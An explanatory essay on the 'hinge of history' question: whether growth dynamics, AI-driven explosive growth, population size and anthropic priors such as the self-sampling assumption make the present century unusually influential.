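The usual explanation for the acceleration is a feedback loop. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. The last link broke when richer families began to have fewer children. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this change to explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even though total world output accelerated over the previous ten thousand years.

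Constant growth has also required more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the growth that research produces with the amount of research done. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes their main result that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years. The country therefore has to double its research effort in that time to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

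The number of researchers could not keep doubling every 13 years for long. At that rate, a single researcher would become 10^70 researchers, one for each atom in the galaxy, in about 3,000 years, and the number of human researchers would reach its limit far sooner. So unless research productivity stops falling or each researcher becomes vastly more capable, growth per person at today's rate must end much sooner than the atom limit on output requires.

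The same data suggest that if research effort stopped growing, living standards would continue to rise, but ever more slowly. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25%, so effort growing by 5.3% a year produces growth of about 1.7%. In the standard model, if effort then stayed constant, growth would halve in about 19 years and fall below 0.3% within a century. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* makes the general point that when ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires an exponentially growing population.

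A shrinking population has a more drastic effect. *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), by the economist Charles Jones, models this case. If the number of researchers falls by a fixed percentage each year, the total amount of research ever done is finite, so knowledge approaches a limit and living standards stagnate while the population dwindles. With the figures above and a decline of 0.5% a year, living standards would level off at a little more than twice today's level. This result holds only if birth rates stay below replacement for centuries and nothing else takes over the work of the missing researchers.

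Magnus Vinding argues that the slowdown may already have begun. In *The future of growth*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he notes that the world economy grew by about 6% in 1965 and has since doubled three times, yet by 2017 was growing by only about 3.5%. Earlier in history, apart from rare fluctuations, growth was faster after three doublings. In his simple model, growth falls after 1965 in the same way as it rose before, to 1.8% in 2037, 1% in 2082 and 0.25% in 2372. Vinding claims that anyone more than 90% confident of seeing faster growth than in the 1960s is overconfident, but he does not claim that the model shows the most likely path. Its only support is a rough match between growth rates before and after the peak, and he allows that Hanson's new growth mode could still arrive.

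### Whether AI could restore the feedback loop

All these arguments for a slowdown assume that people do the research. If AI systems could do it, the economy could again turn extra output into extra researchers, by building more computers. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find implies a slowdown with human researchers, but the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2023 that even with this estimate, AI researchers would make explosive growth hard to avoid. Suppose machines and AI workers do everything, and doubling their number multiplies output by 2^α with technology unchanged. Doubling research at the same time eventually multiplies technology by 2^0.32. Together these multiply output by 2^(α + 0.32), so output more than doubles if α is above 0.68. Each round of investment then pays for a proportionally larger one, and growth accelerates.

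The Foundation for American Innovation finds this unconvincing. It argues in an essay that the return of 0.32 would probably fall towards zero as research expanded, and that the growth of the whole economy depends on whatever is essential but hard to improve. If AI makes most goods very cheap, people will spend most of their money on the rest. The foundation expects AI to speed growth up temporarily, perhaps dramatically, but doubts that it could sustain growth of 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

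By September 2026 there was some evidence on the first step, whether AI speeds up AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when such a speed-up would sustain itself without more staff or computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for AI models. Gaining one point on the index takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. If that point makes AI research 15% more productive, researchers can make algorithms another 15% more efficient without additional resources, and the loop continues. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9% per point since AI agents that write software came into use. On these figures, the loop adds to progress but cannot yet accelerate it unaided, although they think it is getting stronger.

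The economists put little weight on the exact numbers. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and almost nothing is known about how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research. Better algorithms have also historically depended on more computing power, which may become harder to obtain. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

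A second group is more worried. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist. They cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. According to Dong Jing's report on the paper for Wallstreetcn (2026), they also cite a study of historical data from three areas of AI research, with central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of progress for each doubling of research effort. If AI did all the research and these returns continued, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The group also gives reasons why this might not happen, including limits on hardware, the difficulty of automating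 all the work, and diminishing returns, according to a Greek report on the paper by InfoCom (2026).

The two papers differ on how many doublings of progress come from each doubling of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume one. Replacing this with 1.2 to 1.9, and leaving the rest of their calculation unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% to between 8% and 13%. Their estimate of 9% falls within that range, so the available data do not settle whether the loop can already sustain itself.

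Neither result is a forecast of economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad abilities that raise output elsewhere, and show that the first could accelerate without the second. Improvements to an algorithm are easier to check than much other work. AI's measured effect on output has been small so far. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by only 0.8% over the next three years. They could be slow to notice a technology improving this fast, but the survey gives no sign that explosive economic growth has begun.

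### Collapse

Karnofsky acknowledges that the growth record does not point to collapse, but a growth model can produce one. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy depletes faster as it grows, output exploded and then plunged. He hopes this is unrealistic, because the model does not let people change their behaviour as resources run low.

Naudé (2023), in *Melancholy Hues*, argues that societal collapse is inevitable because cleaner technology will not reduce the human burden on the environment enough and voters will not accept a deliberate shrinking of the economy. He also points out that earlier predictions of this kind have a poor record. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s. Instead, synthetic fertiliser and trade helped to feed a growing population, and deaths from famine fell from about 50 per 100,000 people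 per decade in the 1960s to 0.5 in the 2010s. This history is a reason to doubt that collapse is inevitable, though it does not show that later warnings are wrong. Wars, pandemics and new technologies could also cause a collapse, and those risks need to be judged separately from the growth record.

Naudé thinks a collapse could clear the way for a new period of growth. If so, the present would be less exceptional, since history could contain many periods of fast growth with collapses between them. The current period would be the last only if the collapse after it were permanent.

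### How long fast growth would last

If growth exploded, fast growth would end much sooner. Karnofsky calculates that an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, because 250 doublings would make it 1.8 × 10^75 times as large, and the galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms. If it doubled every month, it would be 1.8 × 10^72 times as large after 20 years, or 240 doublings. The table again uses a threshold of one present-day world economy per atom, and its results are rounded.

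| Rate of growth | Years to the limit, solar system | Years to the limit, galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 6,600 | 8,100 |
| 30% a year | 500 | 610 |
| Doubling every year | 190 | 230 |
| Doubling every month | 16 | 19 |
| Doubling every 15 days | 8 | 10 |

At the faster rates, the relevant figures are those for the solar system, since nobody could travel far beyond it in 16 years. Energy would run short sooner. If energy use doubled along with the economy, it would exceed the Sun's entire output after about 44 doublings, which would take 44 years at one doubling a year and less than four years at one a month. As before, these limits may not apply to measured GDP.

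A slowdown would also make the period of fast growth short. In Vinding's symmetrical model, the world economy grows by 1% a year or more for only about 250 years, from about 1830 to 2082. Growth peaks in 1965 in his model, whereas in an explosion the peak is still to come. Growth could continue at today's rate for thousands of years only if research effort kept doubling without setting off an explosion, or if ideas stopped getting harder to find. That is possible, but neither the historical record nor standard growth theory gives much reason to expect such a balance.

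## Getting from unusual growth to unusual influence

Growth will probably continue at today's rate for only a small part of a long human future, which makes the present unusual. But an unusual period isn't necessarily an influential one. An example from the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* is the year with the highest share of Americans named Zach, which is unusual in a way that doesn't matter to the distant future. An argument that growth makes the present influential has to explain why fast growth, or something that comes with it, lets a unit of resources do more good.

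In the same comments, MacAskill says people could have more influence per unit of resources if they know more, if the population is smaller, or if there are more numerous or more important pivotal moments that they can affect. Their influence falls as others spend more on the long-run future, and as it becomes more likely that an earlier event has already settled how that future will go.

### Moving faster through the possible inventions

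MacAskill links growth to influence mainly by arguing that fast progress brings people sooner to whichever inventions determine the future. Progress is almost certainly fast by historical standards. Karnofsky points to Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery, which starts in 4 million BC and devotes 553 of its 654 pages to the time since 1500. He concedes that such books may favour the recent past but thinks the overall picture is right. A commenter on MacAskill's post adds that people will eventually run out of new things to do, so if the event that determines the future is something new, it will probably happen while new things are still frequent.

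This makes a decisive invention more likely in any given year. The chance per person rises by less, because far more people are alive now than in most of history. But even if half of everyone who has ever lived was born after 1500, which is a generous assumption, Asimov's book would still have more than five pages on their discoveries for every page on everyone else's. If page counts are a fair guide to the chance of a decisive invention, that chance has been unusually high per person over the last five centuries, as well as per year.

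Whether faster innovation gives an altruist more influence per unit of money depends on what the money funds. If a society makes ten major inventions in a century instead of one, and each has a 1% chance of being decisive, the chance of a decisive invention in that century rises from 1% to almost 10%. An altruist who funds safety research on one particular invention gains no influence from the faster pace, because that invention still has a 1% chance of being decisive. An altruist who funds a body to inspect every new technology for a century may gain influence, because the inspectors will deal with ten inventions instead of one. But they will also have a tenth of the time for each, which could cancel the gain.

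Economists who study existential risk have found a similar difference between risk per year and total risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological development may raise the risk of catastrophe per period in the short run but still make it less likely that a catastrophe ever happens, partly because society spends less time at each level of technology. This reduces what they call state risks, which apply for as long as society stays at a given level (Goff 2025). Other risks come from the steps between levels, such as dangerous experiments. According to a passage from the paper in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), doing the same experiments sooner leaves their total risk unchanged, unless risk rises more than in proportion to the pace. For example, if working twice as fast makes each year four times as risky, the total risk doubles even though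 the risky period is half as long. A high risk per year may therefore mean only that fast growth has brought the dangers closer together in time, not that the future depends on them more than it otherwise would.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Will the vast majority of technological progress happen in the longterm future?* argues that although influential times are likely to be times of fast technological progress, they may not be times of fast economic growth. Progress comes from thinking and computation, and people could keep finding better ways to use a constant supply of both. Since most of the thinking will happen in the distant future, most of the progress may happen then too.

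Bloom and colleagues estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25%. On that estimate, if research effort stayed constant from now on, technology would need roughly 50,000 years to improve by the same factor as in 150 years of growth at 1.7% a year, which is about 3.6 doublings. A million years of constant effort would add about five doublings, and a billion years about eight. The post could therefore be right that most progress is still to come. But if every doubling is equally likely to bring the decisive invention, an average century in that million years would be about one five-thousandth as likely to bring it as a century of growth at 1.7%.

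### A small civilisation on one planet

MacAskill also argues from the size of today's civilisation. If humanity settles other stars, nearly everyone who ever lives will live after that, and he sees three reasons why people on a single planet might have more influence than those later people. One disaster could kill everybody, as Parfit said. A given sum of money is a much larger share of all resources than it would be in an interstellar economy. And one person can now communicate with almost anyone else immediately, whereas a message would take four years to reach the nearest star and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. MacAskill thinks this argument, especially the part about size, should make us considerably more confident that the present is influential.

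He then gives reasons not to overstate it. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but he puts the risk of an asteroid collision at about one in a hundred million a year, or one in a million a century. Astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, and many mammal species survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Almost two-thirds of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk this century comes from AI that pursues goals of its own, a risk roughly 100,000 times that from asteroids. An AI able to kill everyone on one planet could probably do the same on two. Distance would also give little protection against a permanent tyranny or a worldwide conversion to a mistaken morality.

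The one-planet stage could also last a long time. MacAskill thinks growth may well slow down, leaving people mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. After that, they might stay within the solar system for even longer. One group could still reach everyone there fairly easily, since light crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour. If the one-planet stage lasts 10,000 years, whatever advantage it gives applies to all hundred centuries in it.

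These points do less to weaken the argument from size, though people disagree about how strong that argument is. In the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a growing population reduces influence per unit of resources by an astronomical amount. If settling other galaxies were about as likely to determine the future as settling the solar system, but happened when there were billions of times as many people, he thought a given sum of money could not have more influence at that later time. MacAskill replied that this was too strong. If people knew no better than a "dart-throwing chimp" how to improve the distant future until they had computers the size of solar systems, the most influential time would come when the population was already vast.

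Also, a generation's small size gives it an advantage only if it is small compared with later generations. Another commenter asked what would happen if every generation, past and future, were a tenth of its size. Each person would control ten times the share of the world's resources but could affect only a tenth as many people, so the two changes would cancel out.

Even then, the advantage may not be a reason to spend now. If the world economy grows by 2% a year, a fixed sum is seven times as large a share of it today as it will be in a century. But a fund whose return matches the growth rate keeps its share, so a saver would not lose this advantage by waiting.

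### Planning while everything changes

Fast growth may also reduce influence. MacAskill argues that very long projects are easier to plan and pay for in a stable world. Since most people care mainly about their own lifetimes, such projects are likely to be badly neglected, and longtermists could find excellent ones that nobody else wants. They lose this advantage in a period of rapid change, because they would have to predict technologies that nobody can foresee.

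His 2019 post gives an example of such a bargain. Nations might one day auction off other solar systems, much as France sold the Louisiana territory to the United States for $15 million. If the returns took thousands of years to arrive, few bidders would care about them, and longtermists could buy enormous influence cheaply.

Rapid change matters more the longer a plan has to last. If there is a 1% chance each year that some unexpected development makes a project useless, a project that pays off only after 50 years has about a 60% chance of lasting that long. At 5% a year, the chance falls to 8%, but a project that pays off after five years still has a 77% chance. The objection is therefore strong against founding an institution to guide the world in 2200, and much weaker against work to prevent a catastrophe that might happen this decade.

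It also counts against saving. The changes that would spoil other long-term plans could also wipe out a fund meant to be spent in 200 years, or leave it with trustees who no longer share the founders' aims. Even someone who expects later times to be calmer and more influential needs the fund to survive the turbulence before then.

### From a special era to a special century

The arguments from inventions and from size give some reason to expect more influence in an era of fast growth on one planet than in most of a very long future, but they give little indication of which part of that era matters most. Karnofsky concludes that this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time, but that does not distinguish it from the others in that small group.

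MacAskill makes the same point with probabilities. He argues that even someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should put at least a 10% chance on it falling in the 10,000 years around the present. This assumes that no other such period will occur, although one could if civilisation collapsed and recovered. The possibility that most technological progress comes later does little to undermine the 10%, because on the rough calculation above, the past 150 years would contain about three-tenths of all the doublings even if research continued at a constant rate for another billion years.

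Spread evenly over 10,000 years, the 10% leaves this century with 0.1%. The shorter the period of fast growth, the larger each century's part.

| Length of the period of fast growth | Centuries sharing the 10% | Chance for each century |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 100 | 0.1% |
| 8,200 years | 82 | 0.12% |
| 1,000 years | 10 | 1% |
| 250 years | 2.5 | 4% |
| 100 years | 1 | 10% |

MacAskill thinks even a 0.1% chance that this is the most important century could be enough to support longtermism, but Karnofsky is less sure. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he mentions the view that much of his case would still follow from a chance that small, but says, "I'm not really sure it does." He says Open Philanthropy's decisions depended on there being "a really good chance" that this is the most important century, or close to it.

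Karnofsky's answer to readers who would rather wait a few thousand years does not supply that chance. He recommends the viewpoint of an observer billions of years old and gives two reasons for thinking on this scale. First, so many people are still to be born that he would look for ways to affect their lives even if he knew of none. Second, he thinks people dismiss strange futures too quickly because they expect the world to stay as it has been for generations, and that a longer view helps them notice which strange futures might happen. These are good reasons to investigate whether this century is decisive, but they apply just as well to someone living in the year 3000.

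Raising the figure for this century well above 0.1% requires evidence about dates. In the interview, Karnofsky argues that automating research could shorten the time needed to reach a galactic civilisation from 100,000 years to ten years or even one. Of his claims, only the 2021 forecasts that AI capable of automating research will arrive before 2100 are specific to this century.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on them. Someone who gives a 10% chance to growth exploding and reaching its limits within this century, and otherwise expects fast growth to last 10,000 years, gets 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 1.1%. If the chance of an explosion is 50%, the result is about 5%. In both cases, almost all of the total comes from the explosion scenario. The true figure could be higher, because a technology that caused an explosion might well be one of the decisive inventions, in which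 case the 10% used for that scenario would be too low.

If an event could fix the future for good, earlier centuries would also be more likely to be the most influential, because such an event can happen only once. Shulman gives the example of a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that humanity either dies out or settles into a permanent arrangement. The chance that neither had happened after 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000. If the most influential time is the one just before the future becomes fixed, the first century gets 9.5% of the total probability instead of an even 1%, and its share of MacAskill's 10% rises from 0.1% to about 1%. At 1 in 100 a year, that share rises to about 6%. Shulman expects the yearly chance to depend more on the level of technology than on the date, rising as people approach the ability to destroy themselves or make an arrangement permanent, and falling afterwards.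 The early centuries gain most if those abilities are close.

But a donor needs less than the full hypothesis, because they only have to compare the present with times their money could reach, perhaps the next thousand years or so. MacAskill concedes this, but he thinks that living early, on one planet and during fast growth would plausibly make people at any time in the next few centuries as influential as people today. The forum essay *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* calculates that if there will be one 20-year period in the next thousand years when altruists should spend their money instead of saving it, and every such period is equally likely, the chance that it is now is 1 in 50. The essay treats this as a reason to be sceptical of claims that the time has come, but not an overwhelming one.

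## Setting a starting probability

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. The 1 in 50 chance that now is the best 20-year period of the next thousand years is a prior, because it treats all fifty periods alike without looking at what happens in any of them. MacAskill's main argument against the hinge of history hypothesis similarly treats everyone who will ever live alike. The resulting prior is so low that he thinks the available evidence cannot make the hypothesis likely. His critics mostly accept the arithmetic, but deny that it applies to the claim Parfit made, or that every person in history should get an equal share of the probability.

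### Treating yourself as a random person

If you are one of 20 guests at a party and know nothing relevant except that the host secretly admires four of them, you should be 20% confident that you are one of the four and 5% confident that you are the guest the host admires most. Mogensen uses this case to illustrate the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all observers in your reference class, which is the group you compare yourself with (here, the guests). MacAskill gives a similar example, in which the chance that you are among the 100 funniest of Scotland's 5.4 million people, before anyone has heard your jokes, is 100 in 5.4 million.

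MacAskill then applies the rule to influence. Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, or ten million centuries. With only a billion people in each century, 10,000 trillion people are still to come. If people also settle 0.1% of the galaxy's hundred billion stars, with as many people around each star as on Earth, the total rises to 10^24. The chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is then 10^6/10^24, or one in a million trillion. He compares this to dealing three royal flushes in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence ten million times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

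He thinks a similar argument works against the weaker claim that people today are among the most influential of the next thousand years. If a hundred billion people live in that time, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000.

### When nobody knows how many people will follow

All these figures assume a particular size for the future, which Parfit's version of the hypothesis does not. Mogensen suggests changing MacAskill's wording to say that the expected number of future people is astronomical, though the actual number may not be. Someone can accept that claim and still think humanity may die out soon.

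One could adapt the prior by dividing by the expected number of people. Let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions, and let E(N) be its expected value. The chance of being among the million most influential people would then be 1/E(N). MacAskill took a similar approach in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, using centuries instead of people. He gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which implies at least a million expected centuries, and concluded that the present century had a one in a million chance of being the most influential.

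Mogensen shows that this is a mistake. The self-sampling assumption gives a probability for each possible size of the future, and the prior is the average of those probabilities:

Pr(top million | N = n) = 1/n

Pr(top million) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

The formulas 1/E(N) and E(1/N) can give very different answers, because large populations contribute most to E(N) and small ones contribute most to E(1/N). Suppose a group is equally likely to have 10 members or 1,000. Its expected size is 505, so 1/E(N) is about 0.2%. But your chance of being the most influential member is 10% if the group is small and 0.1% if it is large, so E(1/N) is about 5%.

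Mogensen gives the example of a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. If they are, N is 7,700, so this possibility alone adds 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. That is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion. The other 90% of cases can only raise the prior further, however many people they contain.

William Kiely had made the same point in the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post. In one of his models, civilisation has a 10% chance of ending this century and otherwise lasts exactly 1,000 centuries. Dividing one by the expected number of centuries gives this century a 0.11% chance of being the most influential. The correct method, averaging this century's chance over the two outcomes, gives 10.09%. MacAskill conceded the error, but answered that longtermists should look only at futures with many people, since their actions matter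 most in those. He said the chance is still tiny in those futures.

### How much of the prior concerns a long future

Almost all of Mogensen's 1.3 × 10^-5 comes from the 10% chance that humanity is about to end. If the other 90% is a future with a trillion trillion people, it contributes only 0.9 × 10^-18. Someone who started with these probabilities and then learned that they were among the million most influential people should conclude, at odds of more than ten trillion to one, that nobody will come after their generation. If they assume a long future instead, their chance of being in the top million is one in a million trillion, as MacAskill calculated.

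A high rank also means little if the world is about to end. If an unstoppable asteroid were approaching, a million of the people now alive would still be the most influential million of all those remaining, although none of them could affect the long-run future. The choice of a million is arbitrary, and the same problem arises when comparing generations. If the present generation is the last, it is certain to be the most influential one left, so a 10% chance that it is the last means at least a 10% chance that no later generation has more influence, however little anyone can do.

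Kiely still thought MacAskill was wrong to consider only futures with many people. Some futures may be short only because people failed to prevent an avoidable catastrophe. Those people were influential even though few people followed them, because they had the power to bring about a vast future. This fits MacAskill's own definition of influence, which concerns what people could do. A short future therefore counts in favour of the present's influence only if people could have prevented its end. We can't tell from the self-sampling assumption how much of the 10% belongs to short futures of that kind.

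Mogensen's reply therefore shows that one in a million trillion is the wrong prior for Parfit's hypothesis, but does not supply the right one. Parfit claims that people now can change the chance of a vast future, not only that they rank highly in influence, so counting people cannot settle how likely his claim is. The risk of extinction gives a donor a separate reason to hurry, since money saved for later does no good if nobody is left to spend it. MacAskill includes that risk in the discount rate (the rate at which a donor marks down good done later), not in influence. A donor who has allowed for it there should not count it again as evidence that the present is influential.

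Comparing the present with the past also gives a low probability. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen thinks this does little to help MacAskill's case, because nobody can pass money to the past and MacAskill believes that people now have more influence than people at any earlier time.

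### Giving early people a larger share

In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Toby Ord objected to spreading the prior evenly over time. He argued that when a series continues indefinitely in one direction, the prior should shrink further along it. Like Shulman, he also pointed out that an early extinction or lock-in rules out a later one.

For his prior, Ord assumes that such a decisive event has the same unknown chance of happening in every century. If all values of that chance between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the outset, then after n centuries without the event, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's law of succession. Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 and leads to 1/(2n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about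 1 in 2,000 on Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 on the Jeffreys prior.

Ord thinks it makes more sense to count lives than centuries. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so this century makes up about a twentieth of human history, rather than the two-thousandth it would be if we counted centuries. That puts the chance of a decisive event this century at about 5% under Laplace's rule or 2.5% under the Jeffreys prior. He adds that the available evidence could easily raise either figure above 10%.

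MacAskill tested the rule on other questions, using Laplace's version for simplicity. The first person to live would have to be 50% confident of being the strongest person in history, even if they knew that billions would follow. If only three people ever live, the rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential. These add up to 3/4, but should add up to 1 because one of the three must be the most influential. The answer also depends on whether one starts counting from the first humans, the first mammals or the Industrial Revolution. And the rule gives the same probability to a permanent victory for any set of values, whether fascist or Kantian, which is inconsistent once there are enough candidates.

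Ord replied that he would not apply the rule to strength when the number of people is known. He meant it for cases where the total is radically uncertain or where one event prevents later ones. For overlapping possibilities, he suggested adjusting the rule by asking how long each would take to have an even chance of happening. He regarded the exact formula as an illustration of his main claim, that the prior should decline over time. He also thought MacAskill's approach proved too much, because it implied almost no chance of extinction or lock-in during the next century.

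Ord and MacAskill disagree partly because they answer different questions. Ord estimates the chance that a decisive event happens this century, while MacAskill estimates the chance that he is one of the most influential people. A decisive event could happen without anyone being able to affect it, so Ord's 5% isn't directly a prior for high influence.

His rule also implies that the decisive event should already have happened, a problem he acknowledged. The chance of 2,000 centuries passing without one is 1 in 2,001 on Laplace's version and about 1 in 80 on the Jeffreys prior. Counting lives in blocks of a twentieth of the total raises these chances to about 1 in 20 and 1 in 8, but only because the rule gives the event an even chance of happening in the first block, whatever the block's size. Another commenter suggested that such a long wait should make people favour priors on which decisive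 events are very rare, which would also make one less likely this century.

In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, Shlegeris (2020) argues that early people are especially influential, relying on ordinary reasons rather than a formula to show that survival depends most on what happens early. A volcanic eruption could have wiped out a small early population. Dangerous technologies may arrive before the ones that protect against them. He also shares Parfit's view that the danger will fall once people have spread into space. If these reasons are good, the main surprise is that we seem to live so early. Suppose a tenth of all the people who have lived so far are alive now. Then being in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first hundred billion people.

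This makes a large difference with MacAskill's numbers. If a trillion trillion people will live, the chance of being among the first hundred billion is one in ten trillion. If the million most influential people are all in that early group, someone who knows they belong to the group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of them. Multiplying the two chances gives one in a million trillion. Thirteen of the eighteen factors of ten in MacAskill's prior therefore come from how early we are, which anyone who believes in such a vast future already accepts. The hypothesis that we are among the most influential people is much less extraordinary if there are good independent reasons to think influence is concentrated early, though the calculation does not prove that it is.

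Shlegeris thinks the surprise should instead make people doubt that they are early. Perhaps the future is not large, or people today live in a later civilisation's simulation of its past, or they are deeply confused about their situation. He also applies the argument to investing. If a fund can grow for a very long time, living early enough to start one makes a person exceptionally important, so anyone who rejects the hypothesis because nobody is likely to be that important should also doubt that such a fund would work. This does not contradict MacAskill's argument as stated, because his definition of influence excludes investment, but the founders of a successful fund would still hold the kind of exceptional position that he finds hard to believe in.

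MacAskill agrees that earlier generations should get more weight. In the comments on his post, he wrote that it matters little whether one builds this into the prior or treats it as evidence afterwards. But he denies that having more people ahead of you makes much difference alone, because the first person who ever lives has only about twice as many lives ahead of them as the median person. If the chance of being among the most influential were proportional to the number of lives ahead, the earliest people would get only twice an equal share, or two in a million trillion instead of one. A larger advantage has to come from something else, such as a decisive event that can happen only once.

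A commenter on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* suggested averaging over several simple patterns as a compromise. Influence might be spread evenly, rise or fall steadily, or have a single peak. Assuming a big future, the commenter put about 1% on the most influential moment falling in the next ten centuries. The commenter raised this to 2%, or about 0.2% per century, because earlier events can affect later ones but not the reverse, and put more than 50% on the moment having already passed. These are one person's judgements, but they show that someone can reject an even spread and still end up far below Ord's 5%.

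### What our importance would imply about extinction

*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) argues that the self-sampling assumption also implies that if we are exceptionally influential, this is evidence that humanity will soon die out.

He works with a person's importance, which differs slightly from influence. A person's importance is the largest expected change, for better or worse, that any action open to them would make to the total value of history, compared with making no difference. Someone who could greatly raise or lower the risk of extinction is therefore important, even if they do nothing and humanity dies out.

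Suppose humanity either dies out soon, after 100 billion people have lived, or survives and the total reaches 100 trillion. In both cases, the most important people are the 10 billion who live during the time of perils. They make up 10% of everyone if humanity dies out soon, but only 0.01% if it survives, so a random person is 1,000 times as likely to be one of them in the first case. Someone who starts with a 5% probability of early extinction has odds of 1 to 19. If they learn that they are one of the important 10 billion, the odds become 1,000 times as high, or 1,000 to 19, and the probability of early extinction rises to about 98%.

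The result does not depend much on the exact totals. With 200 billion people in the short future instead of 100 billion, the probability is still about 96%, as the Global Priorities Institute points out in its summary of the paper.

Mogensen looks for ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to suppose that the risk of extinction will never fall, so that most people in history face a danger like ours. But if the risk stayed at 15% a century, humanity would be more than 50% likely to die out within 450 years and more than 99% likely to do so within 3,000. Another is to suppose that the risk will rise again in the very distant future, for example when the stars burn out. But people then would still be much less important than we are, because far fewer lives would remain to be saved.

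Mogensen leans towards the answer that we may be almost powerless, though he says he doesn't know which answer is right. The period could be as dangerous as Sagan and Parfit thought, yet the problems could be so large and complex that nothing an ordinary person does changes the odds. In that case we wouldn't be exceptionally important, and the argument's starting premise would be false. In the terms used here, the present could still be pivotal, but it would not be influential. Either answer is bad news for someone who hopes to secure a long future.

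### How the self-indication assumption changes the result

Mogensen's argument is a variant of the doomsday argument, which starts from how early we live instead of how important we are. He uses an estimate that roughly 60 billion people were born before us. In his example, if 100 billion people ever live, a random person is 1,000 times as likely to have exactly our place in the order of births as they would be if 100 trillion ever live. This again raises the probability of early extinction from 5% to 98%.

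Many philosophers answer the doomsday argument with the self-indication assumption, the rule that you should weight each possible world's prior probability by the number of observers in it. The idea is that your existence is less surprising if many people exist. In the example, this rule first multiplies the odds of the long future by 1,000. Learning that you live early then divides them by 1,000, which returns the probability of extinction to 5%.

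The self-indication assumption also has a strange consequence. In an example from Bostrom, physicists have two theories that fit their data equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Under the assumption, a philosopher could tell them that a cheap experiment to decide between the theories is unnecessary, because the one with more observers is already a trillion times as likely.

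MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption but points out that his own argument doesn't need it. He starts from a given number of people, and the rule only changes how likely each number is. It does affect Mogensen's average over different numbers. The rule multiplies the probability of each N by n/E(N), so the average becomes

Σ (1/n) × n × Pr(N = n)/E(N) = 1/E(N)

This is the formula Mogensen rejected, but it holds only for someone who does not yet know when they live. In his example, the rule at first makes early extinction extremely unlikely. Learning that you belong to the generation now alive returns the probability of early extinction to the original 10%. Then, if influence is equally likely to fall on anyone, the chance of being among the million most influential people is again about 1.3 × 10^-5.

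Mogensen argues that the rule cannot block his newer argument, because it can cancel only one piece of evidence. Once it has cancelled the evidence from when we live, it cannot also cancel the evidence from our importance. He says that you can know your place in time, in the bare sense of "I am here now", without knowing how important you are.

In Mogensen's worked example, however, the second piece of evidence seems to add nothing. The 10 billion important people are all among the first 100 billion, whether or not humanity survives. Someone who knows that they are among the first 100 billion therefore has a 10% chance of being important in either case, and learning that they are important doesn't favour extinction. It would favour extinction only if they had initially expected the 10 billion important people to be scattered at random through all of history. An early person's chance of being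 important would then be only 0.01% if humanity survived. The table starts from a 5% probability of early extinction and uses the same numbers.

| Starting assumptions | What the person learns | Probability of early extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling only | That they live early | 98% |
| Self-sampling and self-indication | That they live early | 5% |
| Both, with all the important people expected early | That they live early and are important | 5% |
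| Both, with important people scattered at random | That they live early and are important | 98% |

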